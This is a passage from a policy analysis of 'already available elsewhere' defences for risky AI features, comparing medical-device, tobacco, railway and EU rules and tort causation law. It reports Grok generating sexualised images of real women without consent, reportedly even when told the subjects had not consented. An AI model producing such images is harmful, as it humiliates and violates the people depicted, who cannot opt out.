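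Traffic data would allow a better test. If d were 1, people would otherwise have made all 1.8 million of Grok's sexualised images of women on other sites, so those sites should have lost visitors while the feature was open. At October's rate, Indicator's ten sites would have received about 2.9 million visits in nine days. If each visit produced one image, their traffic should have fallen by about 60% in early January, then recovered after X restricted the feature.

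The Institute's broader figures make the test harder. Its ten busiest sites received 161 million visits in three months, or about 16 million every nine days, so the same switch would have reduced their traffic by only 11%. A quarterly total can't reveal a dip of a week or two. Daily figures might, but until someone checks them, "well below 1" is a reasonable but unmeasured estimate of d.

Even people who would otherwise have used another site may have done a different amount of harm by using Grok. A bikini picture is usually less explicit than a fake nude, which lowers h1. But Grok posted its picture beneath the woman's own photo, where her friends and followers would see it. The Institute found that public humiliation was a common motive for making such images, and someone with that motive who used a nudify site still had to find an audience.

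The better-known chatbots did not offer the same thing either. When Bloomberg reporters tested ChatGPT for an article that The Star carried, it refused to change real people's clothing into sexualised attire.

### The investigations

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the restrictions of 14 January but continued the investigation, saying it wanted to know what had gone wrong. In February, it explained the limits of the Online Safety Act's coverage of AI chatbots.

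On 14 October, Ofcom moved to the stage of deciding whether X broke the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom also narrowed the case. Ofcom had found that some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age, and X had since changed its systems. The rest of the investigation concerns illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints. The article also reports that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images on request, even when users said the subjects had not consented. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still lists the case as open.

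EU regulators opened cases under both data protection law and the Digital Services Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X had therefore published no assessment of the effects an image editor might have inside a social network of that size. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle described the European Commission's investigation as still pending.

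### The EU ban

While these cases were still running, the EU banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate content of people without their consent. An amendment to its AI Act entered into force on 27 July, as ComplexDiscovery reported, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) shows that the EU ban covers more than purpose-built nudification sites. A company may not sell a system designed for nudification, or a general one that lacks reasonable measures to prevent it. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of those measures. Using a system for nudification is also illegal. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Tech Policy Press.

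As described, the ban doesn't depend on marginal risk, so a company without safeguards can't defend itself by showing that many other sites would have made the same picture.

It is less clear how much of the Grok episode the ban would have covered. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes the ban as applying to realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis, which might fall outside that wording. The Commission's guidelines may settle this, but they are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

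The Commission is also looking at how people find these tools. Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that it has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop nudify apps from spreading on their platforms.

### Four default settings

A company that doesn't want to cancel a feature can still choose its default, the setting that applies when the user does nothing. There are four main options:

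- **Off:** the feature doesn't work, and users can't turn it on by themselves. An employer or a parent might have to do it.
- **Opt-in:** the feature stays off until a user finds the switch and turns it on.
- **Prompted:** the product asks every user whether to turn the feature on.
- **On unless refused:** the feature works until a user turns it off.

Companies sometimes call a prompted feature "opt-in" because the user has to agree. But it can reach far more people than a feature that users must find and turn on in a settings menu, since everybody sees a prompt and few people explore the menu.

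The next table uses the same messaging app with 500 million users but adds a switch for the voice-copying button. The figures are again invented. Each person who misuses the button does so once, and the success rates are the same as before.

| Default | People with the button on | Share who misuse it | Harmful uses (U) | Diversion share (d) | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
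| Opt-in | 10 million | 1% | 100,000 | 0.7 | 27,000 |
| Prompted | 150 million | 0.2% | 300,000 | 0.3 | 189,000 |
| On unless refused | 450 million | 0.1% | 450,000 | 0.2 | 324,000 |

The last row has the lowest misuse rate, but its added harm is 12 times that of opt-in. Fraudsters are more likely than other people to look for the switch, so opt-in produces a small group of users with a high misuse rate. A company that chose the default with the lowest misuse rate would therefore choose the one that adds the most harm.

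An assessor also has to ask whether the people affected by a feature can refuse it. Grok's users could decide whether to edit a photo, but the women in the photos, like anyone else with a public photo on X, could not opt out. A costume performer quoted in The Star posted a refusal of consent on X and tried blocking Grok, but neither worked. The same question arises with face identification in smart glasses, where passers-by cannot change the settings the wearer chooses.

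### How strongly defaults affect people

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). By a standard conversion, an effect of this size would raise an option's uptake from 30% to about 60%.

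The effect varied widely around the average. Most of the studies found a positive effect, but several found no significant one, and in two, people were less likely to end up with the option when it was the default. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the normal state. People are likely to see a default in both ways when a well-known company has chosen it for its own product.

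The true average may be smaller. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that don't, so the average of published studies tends to be too high. In *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a collection of more than 400 results on nudges, which are small changes to how people are offered a choice. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations before they corrected for the missing studies and 0.04 afterward, with an interval from 0 to 0.14.

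DellaVigna and Linos (2022) found a similar gap without having to estimate what was missing. In *RCTs to Scale*, they obtained the full records of two organisations that test nudges for American government bodies. Nudges in academic journals had raised the target behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The average across the organisations' 126 trials was 1.4 points.

This criticism applies less to defaults than to nudges in general. The two organisations mostly tested nudges such as reminders and reworded letters, and Maier and colleagues did not rule out an effect for changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults. Unlike a reminder, a default also works partly by sparing people the effort of acting. It is reasonable to expect defaults to matter, but risky to use 0.68 in a forecast for a particular feature. A software company can get a better estimate by randomly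 assigning users different defaults and counting how many in each group end up with the feature on.

### Two ways to publish a private chat

In 2025, users of two AI products exposed private conversations to strangers. In both products, chats were private by default.

ChatGPT users could share a chat by creating a link to it. Search engines could find the chat only if the user also ticked a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". Smaller text under the box explained that the chat could then appear in web searches. Stokel-Walker (2025), in *Google Is Indexing ChatGPT Conversations*, found nearly 4,500 such chats through Google, some about intimate subjects such as mental health. OpenAI removed the option within a day or so. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the option created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to".

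The Meta AI app, which Meta launched in April 2025, included a public feed called Discover. To post a chat there, a user pressed a share button, saw a preview and pressed another button. *The Meta AI App Is a Privacy Disaster* (Silberling, 2025) reported that people were publishing questions about tax evasion, legal trouble and their health, apparently without knowing it. Meta later added a warning that posts were public.

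| | ChatGPT | Meta AI app |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Private | Private |
| What the user had to do | Press share, tick a box, create the link | Press share, then publish from a preview |
| Who could see the chat | Anyone who found it through a search engine | Anyone browsing the feed |
| Name attached | None, unless the chat contained one | The user's profile name |

Neither company exposed people by default, so a safety reviewer who checked only whether the setting was opt-in would have approved both designs. But some users did not understand what they were agreeing to. "Share" usually means sending something to a friend, and a person can press two buttons without realising that the second one makes the chat public. A reviewer could have discovered this by having a few dozen testers share a chat and asking them right afterwards who could read it.

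Meta's design was probably worse for each person affected, because it showed the chat, with a profile attached, to people who hadn't searched for it. But ChatGPT had far more users. Cox (2025) reported in *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* that a researcher had collected these conversations. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so even if every chat came from a different person, only about one user in 7,000 had made a chat searchable. The Meta AI app had about 6.5 million downloads by mid-June, so about one user in 65 would have had to expose a chat to reach the same number.

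Some of those 100,000 people meant to publish their chats, and many of the chats were harmless. For those who published by mistake, the diversion share was close to zero, since hardly anyone would have put the same conversation on a public web page by accident. OpenAI also fixed the problem with little loss to users. It removed the search option but kept the links, so people could still send a chat to a friend.

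## How safety regulators compare new products with old ones

Regulators had to decide how much existing products should count in favor of a new one long before AI companies raised the question, and they adopted very different rules. In the United States, a new hip implant could go on sale because it resembled older implants, while the maker of a new e-cigarette has to consider the product's effect on people who have never smoked.

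### Medical devices in the United States

Since 1976, the maker of a new medical device has been able to sell it in the US by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. Shapiro writes in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* that 98% of the devices that need review before sale take this route, and defends it as right for most of them. The main alternative, premarket approval, requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

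The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the legal test for comparing a new medical device with one already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technological characteristics or differences that do not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness". If the characteristics differ, the maker must also show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A device that fails the test goes into the highest-risk class by default.

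A device can serve as a predicate unless the FDA took it off the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. If a company withdraws a dangerous implant on its own, other companies can still use it as a predicate.

Congress seems to have wanted more caution than this. In 1976, a House committee wrote that officials should read the term "substantially equivalent" narrowly "where necessary to assure the safety and effectiveness of a device" (quoted in FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*). In *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*, O'Reilly (2019) recalls helping to negotiate the law and calls equivalence "a temporary bridge" between old devices and new ones.

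### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

In July 2008, the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant in which metal moved against metal. DePuy had not run a clinical study. By 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales had reported that about 13% of patients with the implant needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

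Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA records to trace the comparisons behind the implant's clearance. They found 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades. The chain ended with three metal hips from before 1976 that surgeons had long since stopped using because they failed much more often than other hips.

The design had also changed along the way. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the FDA accepted the ASR XL because its surface, metal-on-metal joint and head size each resembled a feature of an earlier device. No earlier device had combined all three. Nobody had to compare the finished implant with the best hips available in 2008, the comparison a patient would have wanted. The Australian joint registry did compare it with conventional hips,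 and its higher failure rate was visible after nine months.

Long chains of predicates are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 back through 771 links between devices and predicates. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* adds that a lack of clear definitions has let the FDA clear heavily altered or even novel devices as equivalent to old ones. Predicate creep is similar to risk creep, except that the design gradually changes as well as the level of risk.

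The FDA has since closed part of the gap. In 2016, it began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal hip implants. Its 2014 guidance also rules out a "split predicate", in which a maker cites one device for its intended use and another, with a different use, for its technology. This rule might not have stopped the ASR XL, because its predicates were all hip implants, and a maker may still combine features from several devices that share an intended use.

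Some evidence suggests that a predicate's safety record matters more than its age. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices were 6.4 times as likely to have the most serious kind of recall if their predicates had had one (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). The study compared them with matched devices, but the matching may have missed some differences in underlying risk. MedTech Dive describes a second study in which devices with older predicates were recalled less often. A likely reason, given in FDA's draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), is that an older implant may have years of safety data. For software, the draft says newer predicates can be better because they may have modern security features. It advises makers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls, but it isn't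 binding, and a later FDA agenda lists it as "under construction".

### What device equivalence would mean for an AI feature

Under a rule like this, a company would have to name one existing tool with the same intended use and provide data on both products, instead of saying that people can already do something "with other tools".

That would be an improvement, but the company could still reach a dangerous feature in small steps. Suppose the first version of the photo feature names the country where someone took a picture, the second names the city, the third the neighbourhood and the fourth the building. Every version has the same intended use, "identify where a photo was taken", and each is fairly similar to the one before. A violent man could use the fourth to find a woman who has moved to escape him, but the company never has to compare that version with the first.

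The device test also leaves out most of the people an AI feature might harm. Under US law, the FDA judges a device's safety for "the persons for whose use the device is represented or intended". This makes sense for a hip implant, because it can injure the person who receives it. The women in Grok's edited pictures weren't its users, so a test limited to intended users would have left out the harm to them.

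The FDA's rule on convenience features also fits AI less well. Under 510(k), a maker can add a convenience feature if it leaves the intended use and the risks unchanged. The FDA's example is a urinary catheter with a built-in thermometer. With AI features, added convenience often changes the risk by itself, so a regulator who borrowed the device rule would have to treat making a task much easier as a change in risk.

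### New tobacco products

US tobacco law sets a test for selling new products. Under the U.S. Code's *Application for review of certain tobacco products*, a product is new if it was not on the US market on 15 February 2007, or if its maker has modified it since. To get permission through the main route, the maker must show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health".

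When the FDA reviews a new tobacco product, it has to judge the risks and benefits for "the population as a whole", including people who don't use the product. Under the U.S. Code, the agency must consider whether current tobacco users become more or less likely to stop, and whether nonusers become more or less likely to start.

Companies that want to market a product as less harmful face a stricter test. The FDA must also consider users "who would otherwise stop using such products" but switch to the new one instead, according to the text CustomsMobile reproduces. The act, as the FDA publishes it, requires the maker to show a benefit from the product "as it is actually used by consumers". A laboratory comparison of the two products won't be enough if smokers add e-cigarettes to their usual cigarettes instead of replacing them.

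Here is an invented example. Smoking does 100 units of harm to each smoker, and a new e-cigarette does 20 units to each user.

| Who takes up the e-cigarette | People | Change in harm for each | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers who would have kept smoking | 10,000 | −80 | −800,000 |
| Smokers who would have quit | 2,000 | +20 | +40,000 |
| People who would never have used tobacco | 30,000 | +20 | +600,000 |
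| Everyone | 42,000 | | −160,000 |

The e-cigarette reduces total harm by 160,000 units. If it attracted 40,000 new users instead of 30,000, it would increase total harm by 40,000 units, even though it would still be only a fifth as harmful as smoking.

The FDA has applied the test strictly to sweet flavours, which appeal to teenagers. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* reports that by January 2025 the agency had authorised 30 tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes and four menthol ones, but none that tasted of fruit, sweets or dessert. The agency wanted evidence that sweet flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes did. So a maker couldn't win authorisation just by showing that its product was safer than a cigarette, since an alternative less tempting to teenagers might help smokers as much.

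Two companies challenged the FDA's refusals, and a federal appeals court sided with them. In April 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the appeals court was wrong to call the refusals arbitrary, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. The justices sent back a narrower question about the FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans, which are roughly equivalent to an AI company's safeguards.

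The choice of comparison matters in tobacco regulation too. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, have argued that the FDA should compare each new product with every tobacco product on the market at the time of the application. Cigarettes are so harmful that almost any new product would look good if the FDA compared it with them alone.

However, Lindblom (2020), who used to run the policy office at the FDA's tobacco centre, points out in *What Is “Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health”* that Congress didn't define "appropriate" in this test, or say how large or how likely the health gain must be. Congress also didn't say whether the FDA may approve a product that could turn out to make public health worse. Lindblom notes that the law leaves these questions almost entirely to the agency.

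If the voice-copying button had to pass this test before launch, the company would estimate how many fraudsters would switch to it from other tools and how many people would commit fraud only because the button was there. It would also count the benefits, such as letting people with throat cancer keep their own voice. X would have needed similar estimates for Grok's image editor, including how many people who had never visited a nudify site would use the editor to nudify photos.

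Those estimates would be rough, so a regulator might allow a small staged launch first if the possible harm wasn't too severe.

### The railway principle

European railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues quote a definition under which a new system "must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art".

"Globally" means that engineers compare the total risk, so one danger may grow if another shrinks by more. Suppose an old tram line kills three pedestrians and one passenger in a typical year, and a driverless replacement would kill one pedestrian and two passengers. The replacement passes because total deaths fall from four to three, even though passenger deaths double. An AI feature that helped a few stalkers could pass in the same way if it also prevented many small frauds. A regulator applying this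 principle to AI might therefore want a separate limit for the most serious harms.

A rule that each new system must be "at least as safe" as the one before it allows no increase in risk. If every system actually meets the rule, risk can't build up over successive comparisons.

EU railway law also restricts which existing systems a company may compare a new one with. Under the common safety method, a 2013 regulation on assessing changes to railways, the existing system must have proved acceptably safe in use, and it must be one that would still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions to the new system and operate in similar conditions. An independent body checks the assessment.

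The three old metal hips would have failed the first condition, since surgeons had already stopped using them. For an AI feature, the same condition would rule out nudify sites as a comparison, because no regulator would approve one. The condition about similar use would matter when a tool moves from an obscure website into an app with 500 million users. The company would have to assess the risk again, even if the software were identical.

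Railway engineers compare a new system with one that society already accepts, whereas AI companies sometimes compare a new feature with whatever similar products are already available. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### The EU General Product Safety Regulation

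The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 to most consumer products that have no safety law of their own. Under Article 6, the existence of less risky products or the possibility of making a product safer "shall not constitute grounds" for considering that product dangerous.

The article protects makers of ordinary products from having to match the safest one on sale, but it does not help a company that argues its product is acceptable because others are just as bad. A kettle that gave people electric shocks would be dangerous even if every other kettle on the market did the same. The regulation defines a safe product as one that presents no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with its use, and those risks must be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection.

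Where no official standard determines whether a product is safe, authorities consider the state of the art and what consumers can reasonably expect. A competitor's safer design can be evidence of both. Suppose one chatbot refuses to locate photos of private homes and stays popular. Its success makes it harder to argue that the safeguard is impossible or that no one would accept it, but doesn't prove that a chatbot without the safeguard is dangerous.

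The maker must analyse the product's risks and keep the documents, but doesn't need permission before selling it. An authority that wants a product withdrawn must establish that it is dangerous. The regulation also lists factors to consider when assessing safety, including risks to children and whether the product can learn and change after sale. It is less clear how far the regulation covers software sold on its own, and it protects consumers' health and safety rather than, say, their privacy. The EU's ban on nudification apps is firmer, because what other sites do doesn't affect whether a company has broken it.

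### California's exclusion for public information

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Neither the photo feature nor Grok's image editor would come close to posing such a risk.

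The law excludes risk from information that the public can already get in a "substantially similar form", as long as that other source isn't itself a foundation model. This exclusion would probably apply when a chatbot recites a page from a microbiology textbook. It is less clear whether it applies when the chatbot combines forty papers into one set of instructions, because only the individual facts were public. If a user describes a failed experiment and the chatbot works out what went wrong, there may be no similar public source for the answer.

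The phrase "substantially similar form" is therefore the most important part of the exclusion. A loose reading would exclude almost anything a model has learned from public text. A stricter reading would consider how hard it is to find the material and put it together. The stricter reading fits the words better, since the law refers to the form of the information as well as its content.

A company may be able to get around the ban on citing other companies' chatbots. If somebody posts a chatbot's dangerous answer on a public forum, the company could cite the forum, which is arguably "a source other than a foundation model".

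The exclusion covers only information, so a company whose AI agent breaks into a power station cannot claim the exclusion because the hacking methods were public.

No regulator approves a claim of similarity in advance. Developers assess catastrophic risk themselves, and the largest must publish how they do it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but a company that wrongly treated a risk as excluded might attract little notice until something went wrong.

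### "Similarly safe or safer models" in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, lets a company do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

The reference must meet three conditions:

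- It was on the market before the Code came out, or it has been through the Code's own risk assessment with an acceptable result.
- The company knows enough about how the model works and which safeguards it has. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
- There is no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then raise no materially different risk scenario and score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks of dangerous ability. The two models must also have no known difference that could be expected to increase the risk. A company that meets these conditions doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk.

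This is a more careful version of device equivalence. A company can rarely inspect a rival's closed model, so it will usually have to use one of its own models or an open-weight model as the reference. The reference must also have acceptable risks, a requirement that would have excluded the old metal hip implants.

The Code still shares a weakness with the 1976 device rules. Companies can use models released before July 2025 as references without putting them through the Code's assessment, much as devices already on sale in 1976 became predicates without proof that they were safe. A company must have no reason to think such a model is unacceptable, but this condition is easier to meet when nobody has tested the model thoroughly.

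The comparison is also between models, so it can miss a change in the product. If a company put an unchanged image model inside a social network, the number of victims could rise without any change in benchmark scores.

A separate rule in the Code does allow comparison with other companies. Developers must protect a model's weights from theft unless anyone can download a more capable model. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. Williams and colleagues read the rule as permitting comparisons for security, but find it less clear whether a company may also relax its safety measures because of a competitor.

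### The six rules side by side

| Rule | Acceptable comparison | Who must show it | Effects on the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A legally sold device with the same intended use, even one its maker has recalled | The maker, before sale | Not counted, apart from intended users |
| US tobacco products | Public health with and without the new product | The maker, before sale | Counted, including people who start |
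| European railways | An existing system that would still win approval | The company making the change, with an independent check | Total risk counted, but not new demand |
| EU consumer products | None that excuses an unsafe product | The maker analyses risk; an authority must establish danger | Consumers counted, especially vulnerable ones |
| California's SB 53 | Similar public information from a source other than a foundation model | The developer judges for itself | Not counted in the exclusion |
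| EU Code of Practice | An acceptable model that the developer knows well | The developer, in its report to the EU's AI Office | Not counted in the comparison |

Only the tobacco test directly counts people who would never have done the harmful thing without the new product. In the invented examples of the photo feature and the voice-copying button, those people caused most of the added harm. The two AI rules compare a model's outputs or abilities with something that already exists, so they provide little information about U or the diversion share.

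A regulator of AI features could combine two of the older rules. It could adopt the railway rule that a company may cite an existing alternative to justify a new product only if that alternative is itself acceptable. It could also require companies to estimate who would switch to the new feature and who would start using one for the first time, as tobacco regulators do. A company that failed the railway test could still report that many people already used the unacceptable alternative, but it would have to count them, as tobacco companies count smokers.

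### Is software too different?

Unlike a hip implant, which has one purpose, a chatbot has thousands. Implants and trams mostly hurt people when they fail, whereas a chatbot can do harm when it works correctly but someone misuses it. Software also changes constantly, and *Navigating regulatory and policy challenges for AI enabled combination devices* argues that comparison with a predicate suits products that stay fixed after approval but works badly for AI that continues to change.

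Review times are also a problem for products that change often. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median review time of 151 days for AI devices on the 510(k) route and 372 days on the route for new kinds of device. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks couldn't wait that long each time, and the wait would keep useful changes from users as well as harmful ones.

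These are good reasons not to send every chatbot update through a medical-device review, but weaker reasons to reject the comparison rules altogether. A regulator can assess one feature at a time, and "finds the address where someone took a photo" is about as specific as many intended uses of medical devices. Most features would need no review, just as the FDA exempts most low-risk devices. Regulators also already consider harm that depends on people's choices, since the tobacco test is almost entirely about who will start using a product and who will stop using one.

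The FDA also regulates software, and in 2024 it authorised 168 devices with machine learning, 159 of them through the 510(k) route. A maker can agree a plan with the FDA in advance that lists the updates it may make without a new application. An AI company could similarly agree that it may improve a feature's speed and accuracy on landmarks, but must apply again before extending it to private homes.

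Almarie and colleagues found such plans in only 28 of the 168 devices. More than a third of the predicates didn't use machine learning at all, and only 49 of the public summaries gave both basic measures of accuracy, which are how often a device catches a disease and how often it correctly rules one out. Outsiders often can't check whether an AI device is as good as the older one.

The hardest difference to overcome is in how products are monitored after they go on sale. Surgeons report hip replacements to national registries, which record the model of implant and whether the patient needs another operation. Australia spotted the ASR XL's failures this way. No registry records which chatbot a stalker used to find an address, and the victim may never find out. A regulator who cleared a feature because it resembled an older tool would be unlikely to discover a mistake unless companies had to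 report, for each feature, the complaints they received and the misuse they detected.

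## What the law of causation says when harm could have come another way

Safety regulators mostly compare products before anyone gets hurt, whereas courts hear claims after an injury, and the injured person usually has to prove that the defendant caused it. The defendant can reply that the injury would have happened anyway, which is the "already available" defence applied to one victim instead of a whole population.

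### The but-for test

Under the *but-for test*, a court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If it would have, the claim normally fails, however careless the defendant was.

The standard example is an English case from 1968, *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*. Three night watchmen began vomiting after drinking tea and went to a hospital. The doctor on duty didn't examine them and told them through a nurse to go home and see their own doctors. One of them, William Barnett, died hours later of arsenic poisoning. The judge found that the doctor should have examined him, but ruled against his widow because the staff could not have given him the antidote in time.

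The judge compared what happened with what would have happened if the doctor had done the job properly, not with what would have happened without a hospital. If a stalker's victim says that a photo feature should have refused pictures of homes, a court likewise compares what happened with what would have happened if the company had added that refusal. Of the five baselines described earlier, this is the same feature plus a safeguard.

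In most civil cases in England and the United States, the claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. A claimant can recover full damages by showing a 51% chance that the defendant caused it, but recovers nothing if the chance is 49%.

### Where courts depart from the test

When two causes would each have done the damage alone, the but-for test gives the odd result that neither counts as a cause. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire in Wisconsin that merged with another of unknown origin and destroyed Kingston's property. Either fire would have destroyed it alone, so the railway could argue that its fire made no difference. Anyone who had started the other fire could have argued the same, and Kingston would have recovered nothing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for all the damage,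 though it suggested that the answer might change if the other fire had been natural or far larger.

Sometimes the claimant knows that one of several careless people caused the harm but can't prove which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail in California fired their shotguns towards a third, Charles Summers, and shot hit him in the eye and lip. Both guns were loaded with the same size of shot, so each hunter was about 50% likely to have caused the eye injury, which fell short of the usual standard of more likely than not. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters and held both liable because neither could show that he wasn't responsible.

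*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) extended this idea to a whole industry. Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, many of them from an identical formula, and she couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. The same court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share of sales unless it proved it could not have made the pills her mother took. If damages were $1 million, a company with 20% of the market would pay $200,000.

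Market-share liability works only if the products are interchangeable, so that a company's sales roughly measure the risk it created. New York's highest court refused to apply the rule to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns differ and their makers sold them in different ways. Chatbots also differ, and one with a tenth of the users and no safeguards might account for most of the stalking done with chatbots.

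The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, went further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Scientists could not establish whose asbestos had started the disease. The judges held that a worker needed to prove only that an employer had materially increased the risk.

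British courts have mainly confined *Fairchild* to diseases with the same gap in the science. Under that rule, a company whose feature raised the general risk of stalking by 10% would not become liable to every stalking victim.

### Routes that someone used and routes that were merely available

The rival cause, a second fire in *Kingston* and a second hunter's shot in *Summers*, had done the damage or might have done it. But when an AI company points to other tools, it usually means tools the offender could have used but didn't.

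Suppose a man uses the photo feature to find his former partner's new home and attacks her there, and the company proves that a free tool would have given him the same address. Lawyers call an unused route like the free tool a pre-empted cause, and it usually doesn't remove responsibility for the harm that occurred. If two people separately set out to kill the same man and one shoots him, the killer is still responsible even if the other would have fired a minute later. Courts also tend to describe the harm precisely, as this attack on this evening, and with the free tool the attacker might have found her a month later or given up.

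A court can reduce damages if something else was almost certain to have harmed the victim anyway. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a 14-year-old boy in New Hampshire lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed the company's uninsulated wires and died from the shock. The state's supreme court left a jury to decide whether the fall would have killed or only injured him. If it would have killed him, the company owed nothing for his lost years of life, only for any suffering from the shock. If it would have injured him, the company owed the value of the life he would have had with those injuries.

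The boy was already losing his balance when he touched the wires. An AI company would need similarly strong evidence that one particular stalker was about to use another tool.

The existing route matters more when the victim complains about a missing safeguard. She has to show that the safeguard would probably have protected her, and the company can answer that the man would have switched to the free tool that same evening. A diversion share of 0.8 wouldn't settle this, because it describes a group rather than this man. The court would ask whether he had heard of the free tool, whether he could install it, and how hard he had already tried to find her.

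### When the user commits the crime

An AI company can also say that the user chose to commit the crime. In California, as Judge Vince Chhabria explained in *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc* (Chhabria, 2024), a third party's wrongdoing breaks the chain of causation only if both the wrongdoing and the injury were unforeseeable. In one case that Chhabria cites, a police officer told a speeding driver to stop in the middle of a highway, and another car hit the stopped one. The California Supreme Court held that the officer had owed the passengers a duty of care.

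When a company argues that people could have used other tools, stronger evidence for that argument makes it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the misuse. If millions of people visit nudify sites, for example, the maker of a new image editor can say that its users had alternatives, but it can hardly also say that the misuse was unforeseeable.

Foreseeable harm doesn't always create a duty. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, had caused a crash. A California appeals court agreed that such crashes were foreseeable but held that Apple had no duty to design the iPhone to prevent them. It compared the phone with a map, a radio, a cup of coffee and makeup, all of which can distract a driver, and worried that the duty would extend to the makers of every such product.

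In *Modisette*, the court came close to accepting the argument from existing alternatives. But it used the examples of the coffee and the map to decide whether a whole category of companies should owe a duty, and it did not find that this driver would have crashed anyway.

### General services and *Twitter v. Taamneh*

On New Year's Day 2017, a terrorist attack at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul killed 39 people. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of one victim argued that social media companies had aided and abetted the attack by hosting ISIS content and recommending it to users.

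The US Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2023. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the court as "leery" of imposing liability for "mere passive nonfeasance", meaning a failure to act. Because the companies had not given more active help, the relatives needed a strong showing that the companies had knowingly assisted the attack. The recommendation algorithms treated ISIS content like any other content. *Supreme Court Defines Limits of Social Media Company Liability*, by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, notes that the relatives also never alleged that ISIS used the platform to plan the attack.

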